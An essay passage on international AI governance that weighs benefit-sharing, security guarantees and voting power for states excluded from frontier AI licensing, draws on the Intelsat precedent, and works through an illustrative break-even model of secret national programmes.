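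Money is more flexible because a government can spend it on whatever it needs. Dennis and colleagues discuss the Windfall Clause, a proposal under which AI companies promise, before they are very rich, to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. The record of such promises is discouraging. OpenAI initially capped investors' returns, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon the cap to attract investors. Governments do little better. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income.

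A security guarantee could be a promise to defend an excluded state or a supply of AI tools that protect its networks. Tools delivered in advance are more dependable than a promise to help during an attack. There is some precedent for such sharing even between rivals, since the United States gives China data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might share benefits with competitors to reassure them about their basic security and economic interests. But a bigger lead makes that reassurance harder to believe, because a competitor would be less able to respond if the United States reversed its policy.

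Giving a country a vote is different from paying it, which is why *Sharing the AI Windfall* separates power-sharing from benefit-sharing. A country can receive generous payments from a body it has no influence over. A vote would be more valuable if the licensed group depended on its result, for example if developers could not activate new chips until an international agency approved them. If the United States could ignore the result, the vote would mainly embarrass it.

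### Why a growing lead weakens the promises

A promise to outsiders is most credible when breaking it would cost more than keeping it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the licensed group earns $1 trillion a year from AI and owes outsiders 5%, or $50 billion. It pays, because defaulting would lose it $80 billion in sales and chip supplies. Later its revenue reaches $5 trillion and it owes $250 billion. If the outsiders' cooperation is then worth only $150 billion to the group, it gains $100 billion a year by defaulting. A percentage share becomes more tempting to withhold as it grows, which is also when outsiders would benefit most from receiving it.

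Dennis and colleagues expect benefit-sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important, and note that international commitments often lack strong enforcement. They also warn that a state that plans around promised benefits and then loses them may be worse off than if it had never been promised any. Conditions on the benefits can deepen this dependence. One of their examples is a rule that recipients may not develop competing models, and licensing would impose the same restriction at the frontier.

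*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain to address this problem, at least from the suppliers' side. The United States and its democratic allies would make three linked commitments: to regulate dangerous frontier AI at home, to share the benefits of safe systems, and to stop non-members from undermining the arrangement, mainly by controlling chip exports and access to cloud computing. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burdens of the other two commitments. Most states willing to accept the terms could join, so the plan is closer to certification than to a fixed list of licensed countries.

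The plan resembles the nuclear bargain, which promised civil technology in return for restraint. O'Keefe acknowledges that some developing countries think that promise was not fully kept, and he therefore wants recipients to help design the compensation package from the beginning. They could choose among subsidised models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, training, and cash.

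A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its frontier hardware and software. This is a serious penalty for Indonesia, which has to import both, but a much weaker one for the United States, which would still have its own developers if it stopped sharing.

O'Keefe argues that benefits must strengthen recipients while remaining "robust to their defection". Terms that protect one side of the bargain often increase the risk to the other. If the group gave Indonesia model weights and a large cluster of training chips, Indonesia could leave the agreement and keep them. Cloud access avoids that risk because the supplier can switch it off, but the supplier could also break its promise and cut Indonesia off.

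Some forms of compensation partly avoid this trade-off. An international fund could own shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to excluded states. Dennis and colleagues consider a version of this fund, which would gain value as the companies succeed. The host government could still seize the shares or tax away the dividends, though this might scare off other investors. The inference-only chips of the hardwired pause could also help. Once chips with a built-in model were in Indonesia, a foreign company could not easily withdraw them and Indonesia could not easily use them for training, though the model would become outdated.

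Most excluded states also have little to trade. Sastry and colleagues compare benefit-sharing with the Nagoya Protocol, which can be seen crudely as a deal that pays countries for their genetic resources. Brazil can withhold a plant sample that a foreign drug company wants. In AI, most governments would instead be offering a promise not to train frontier models, which is worth little from a country that could not train one anyway.

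### Intelsat's changing votes

Intelsat, an international consortium founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is an unusual case of the leading country accepting a smaller share of the votes. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and money to build a system alone, but it chose a joint one to win a quick success against the Soviet Union and gain influence in developing countries. It also needed other governments to agree on radio frequencies and ground stations.

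The founders initially allocated votes by expected use of the system, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States just over 60% of the votes, and a cap on newcomers' total share guaranteed that it would always keep more than half.

The United States, the largest member, still needed some votes from other members. The 1964 *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required another 12.5% of the votes on top of the largest member's for 14 kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, the budget and the charges to users. For a few of these, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so if those three sided with Washington, the Europeans could delay those few decisions but not block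 them for good.

In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. The agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and a conference within three months of it, with the aim of having new terms in force by January 1970. But the old terms had no expiry date and would continue until new ones replaced them. Under the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), two-thirds of the member states, together holding two-thirds of the shares, had to approve the new terms. The United States held more than a third of the shares, so it could have kept the old terms indefinitely by withholding its approval.

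It did not, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973, about three years late. No member could now cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. The board could also approve a measure if all but three of its roughly 20 governors agreed, whatever their voting shares, so the United States could no longer be sure it could block a measure on its own. Every member state had one vote in an assembly that dealt with general policy and amendments.

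Forethought explains the concession in terms of bargaining power and American priorities. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position in later talks. The United States cared most about early decisions, especially the choice of satellites that worked with simple ground stations in poor countries. Once it had the system it wanted, it gave up influence it needed less.

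An AI lead could grow instead, and Forethought concedes that the United States would then be less willing to make this trade. But the United States also has a reason to be more willing, because its AI chip supply depends on the Netherlands and Taiwan more than its satellite technology depended on any ally. These allies could insist on stronger terms than Intelsat's, such as licences that lapse unless the excluded states renew them. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* recommends an explicitly interim, time-bound arrangement for the first project to develop artificial general intelligence, and Intelsat's example suggests that such an arrangement needs a deadline that the leader cannot extend alone.

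Intelsat's benefits to poor countries lasted for decades, but they depended on a political motive that eventually disappeared. Its rules required it to charge poor countries the same rates as rich ones, so when competition reduced prices in rich countries, poor countries got the lower prices too. By then the Cold War was over, and the United States had less reason to pay for goodwill. Rich countries stopped supporting the organisation in its original form, and it became a private company in 2001.

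Intelsat's members also gave up less than a state excluded from frontier AI would. European governments considered threatening to build a rival but realised that they lacked the technology. The interim terms did not allow separate regional systems, but the 1973 agreement created a procedure for approving them. Armed forces built their own satellites throughout both periods. France could use the joint system without giving up an industry in which it was a few months behind.

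### A break-even calculation

The following calculation only illustrates how many outsiders would have to cheat before restriction became more dangerous than open development. Its risks are assumptions, and each covers the whole life of the regime and is independent of the others.

Suppose twelve developers would train frontier models if nobody restricted them. Licensing admits three and excludes the other nine, which are each in a different state. In an open race, each developer would have a 2% chance of causing a disaster. Better safety work would reduce this to 1% for each licensed developer. Each excluded state starts a secret programme with probability d, and each secret programme has a 10% chance of causing a disaster.

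1. With open development, the chance that all twelve avoid disaster is 0.98¹², or 78.5%. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore 21.5%.
2. With three licensed developers and no cheating, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.99³, or 97.0%, so the risk is 3.0%.
3. An excluded state causes a disaster only if it starts a programme and the programme goes wrong, which has a probability of 0.1 × d. The chance that all nine avoid disaster is (1 − 0.1d)⁹.
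4. Restriction and open development are equally safe when 0.970 × (1 − 0.1d)⁹ = 0.785. Dividing by 0.970 gives (1 − 0.1d)⁹ = 0.809.
5. The ninth root of 0.809 is about 0.977. So 0.1d is about 0.023, and d is about 23%.

Restriction is safer if each excluded state has less than a 23% chance of starting a secret programme. At that level, about two of the nine would do so on average. Here is how the answer changes with the risk from each secret programme and with a chance that the licensed group abuses its power, which counts as a disaster too:

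| Risk from each secret programme | Chance of abuse by the licensed group | Break-even d | Average number of secret programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 47% | 4.2 |
| 10% | None | 23% | 2.1 |
| 20% | None | 12% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 5% | 18% | 1.6 |

To get the last row, multiply the licensed group's 97.0% by 0.95, which gives 92.2%, and repeat the last two steps.

If licensing did not make the licensed developers any safer, the break-even would be 20% instead of 23%, because a 20% chance of a programme with a 10% risk is the same 2% risk that an open developer would have posed. Most of the benefit in this example therefore comes from removing nine developers, and a little comes from making the other three safer.

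The choice of comparison therefore matters. Suppose governments applied the licence conditions to all twelve developers instead of excluding any. If this reduced each developer's risk to 1%, the total risk would be 11.4%, about half that of the open race. Exclusion would then be safer only if d was below 10%, or below about 4% with the added risk of abuse. Supporters of a short list would have to argue that governments could not hold all twelve developers to the same conditions as three, which may be true but needs its own evidence.

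### Evidence and guesses in the inputs

The best-supported input is the number of developers near the frontier, which was about eleven in late 2026. The 2% and 1% are guesses. Most race models suggest that developers take more care when they have fewer rivals, but none can measure how much more.

The 10% risk for a secret programme is also a guess. It could be too low, because a hidden team might skip tests and avoid asking outsiders for help. It could also be too high, because the team would probably have fewer chips than a licensed developer, and its model might therefore be too weak to cause the worst disasters. The 5% chance of abuse has even less evidence to support it.

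Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison of countries inside and outside the nuclear treaty provides some indirect evidence about d. But their figures include many countries that did not want a bomb, whereas the nine states here could all have built frontier models. The figures are also yearly, so they don't translate directly into a probability over the life of a regime. Still, the nuclear record suggests that d varies a great deal with a state's enemies and its dependence on the United States.

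Detection would raise the share of excluded states that could attempt secret programmes before restriction lost its advantage. If inspectors stopped 30% of these programmes before they became dangerous, that share would rise to a third.

The result also depends on the assumption that excluded governments act independently. They might instead copy one another or leave together after a broken promise. If all nine either cheated or complied as a group, the break-even would rise to about 31%, because several disasters would often overlap and count only once. But if they all cheated, the chance of disaster would be 62%, so a regime that looks safe on average could still depend on the group choosing to comply.

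### How much compensation would have to change d

Suppose each excluded state would have a 30% chance of starting a secret programme if it received no compensation. If each programme carries a 10% risk, the total risk is 26%, which is worse than under open development. If compensation reduces the chance of a secret programme to 10%, the total risk falls to 11%. Even a generous package would not justify restriction if it reduced that chance only to 25%.

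The kind of compensation matters as much as the amount. Suppose the licensed group shares training chips, and this halves d from 30% to 15%. If the chips also let a state that cheats build a more capable model, doubling the risk from its programme to 20%, the total risk is unchanged. Dennis and colleagues also note that sharing AI technology can bring a lagging state close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile. Money and access to finished services help a cheating state less.

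It also matters which governments respond. Suppose two of the nine governments fear a nearby enemy and each has a 90% chance of starting a programme, while the other seven each have a 5% chance. The average is 24%, and the total risk is about 22%. Cutting the seven governments' chances to zero would reduce the total risk only to about 20%. Cutting the other two governments' chances to 50% each would reduce it to about 15%, even though both would still be quite likely to start a programme.

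Cheap access to models would probably do little for those two. A credible security guarantee could do more and, if they fear the licensed group itself, so could a right to inspect the licensed laboratories. South Korea, whose motive might be commercial, would probably care more about revenue, votes and a firm date on which its companies could compete again. Payments to Kenya or Peru would hardly change d, since neither is likely to attempt a secret programme. The payments could still be fair, and they might make both governments more willing to support inspections elsewhere.

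If the most dangerous states received the most compensation, a government that saw a neighbour receive a security guarantee for giving up a frontier programme might start one to get a similar offer. The licensed group could reduce that incentive by fixing who qualifies before the talks begin, or by offering the same basic package to every state that accepts inspection.
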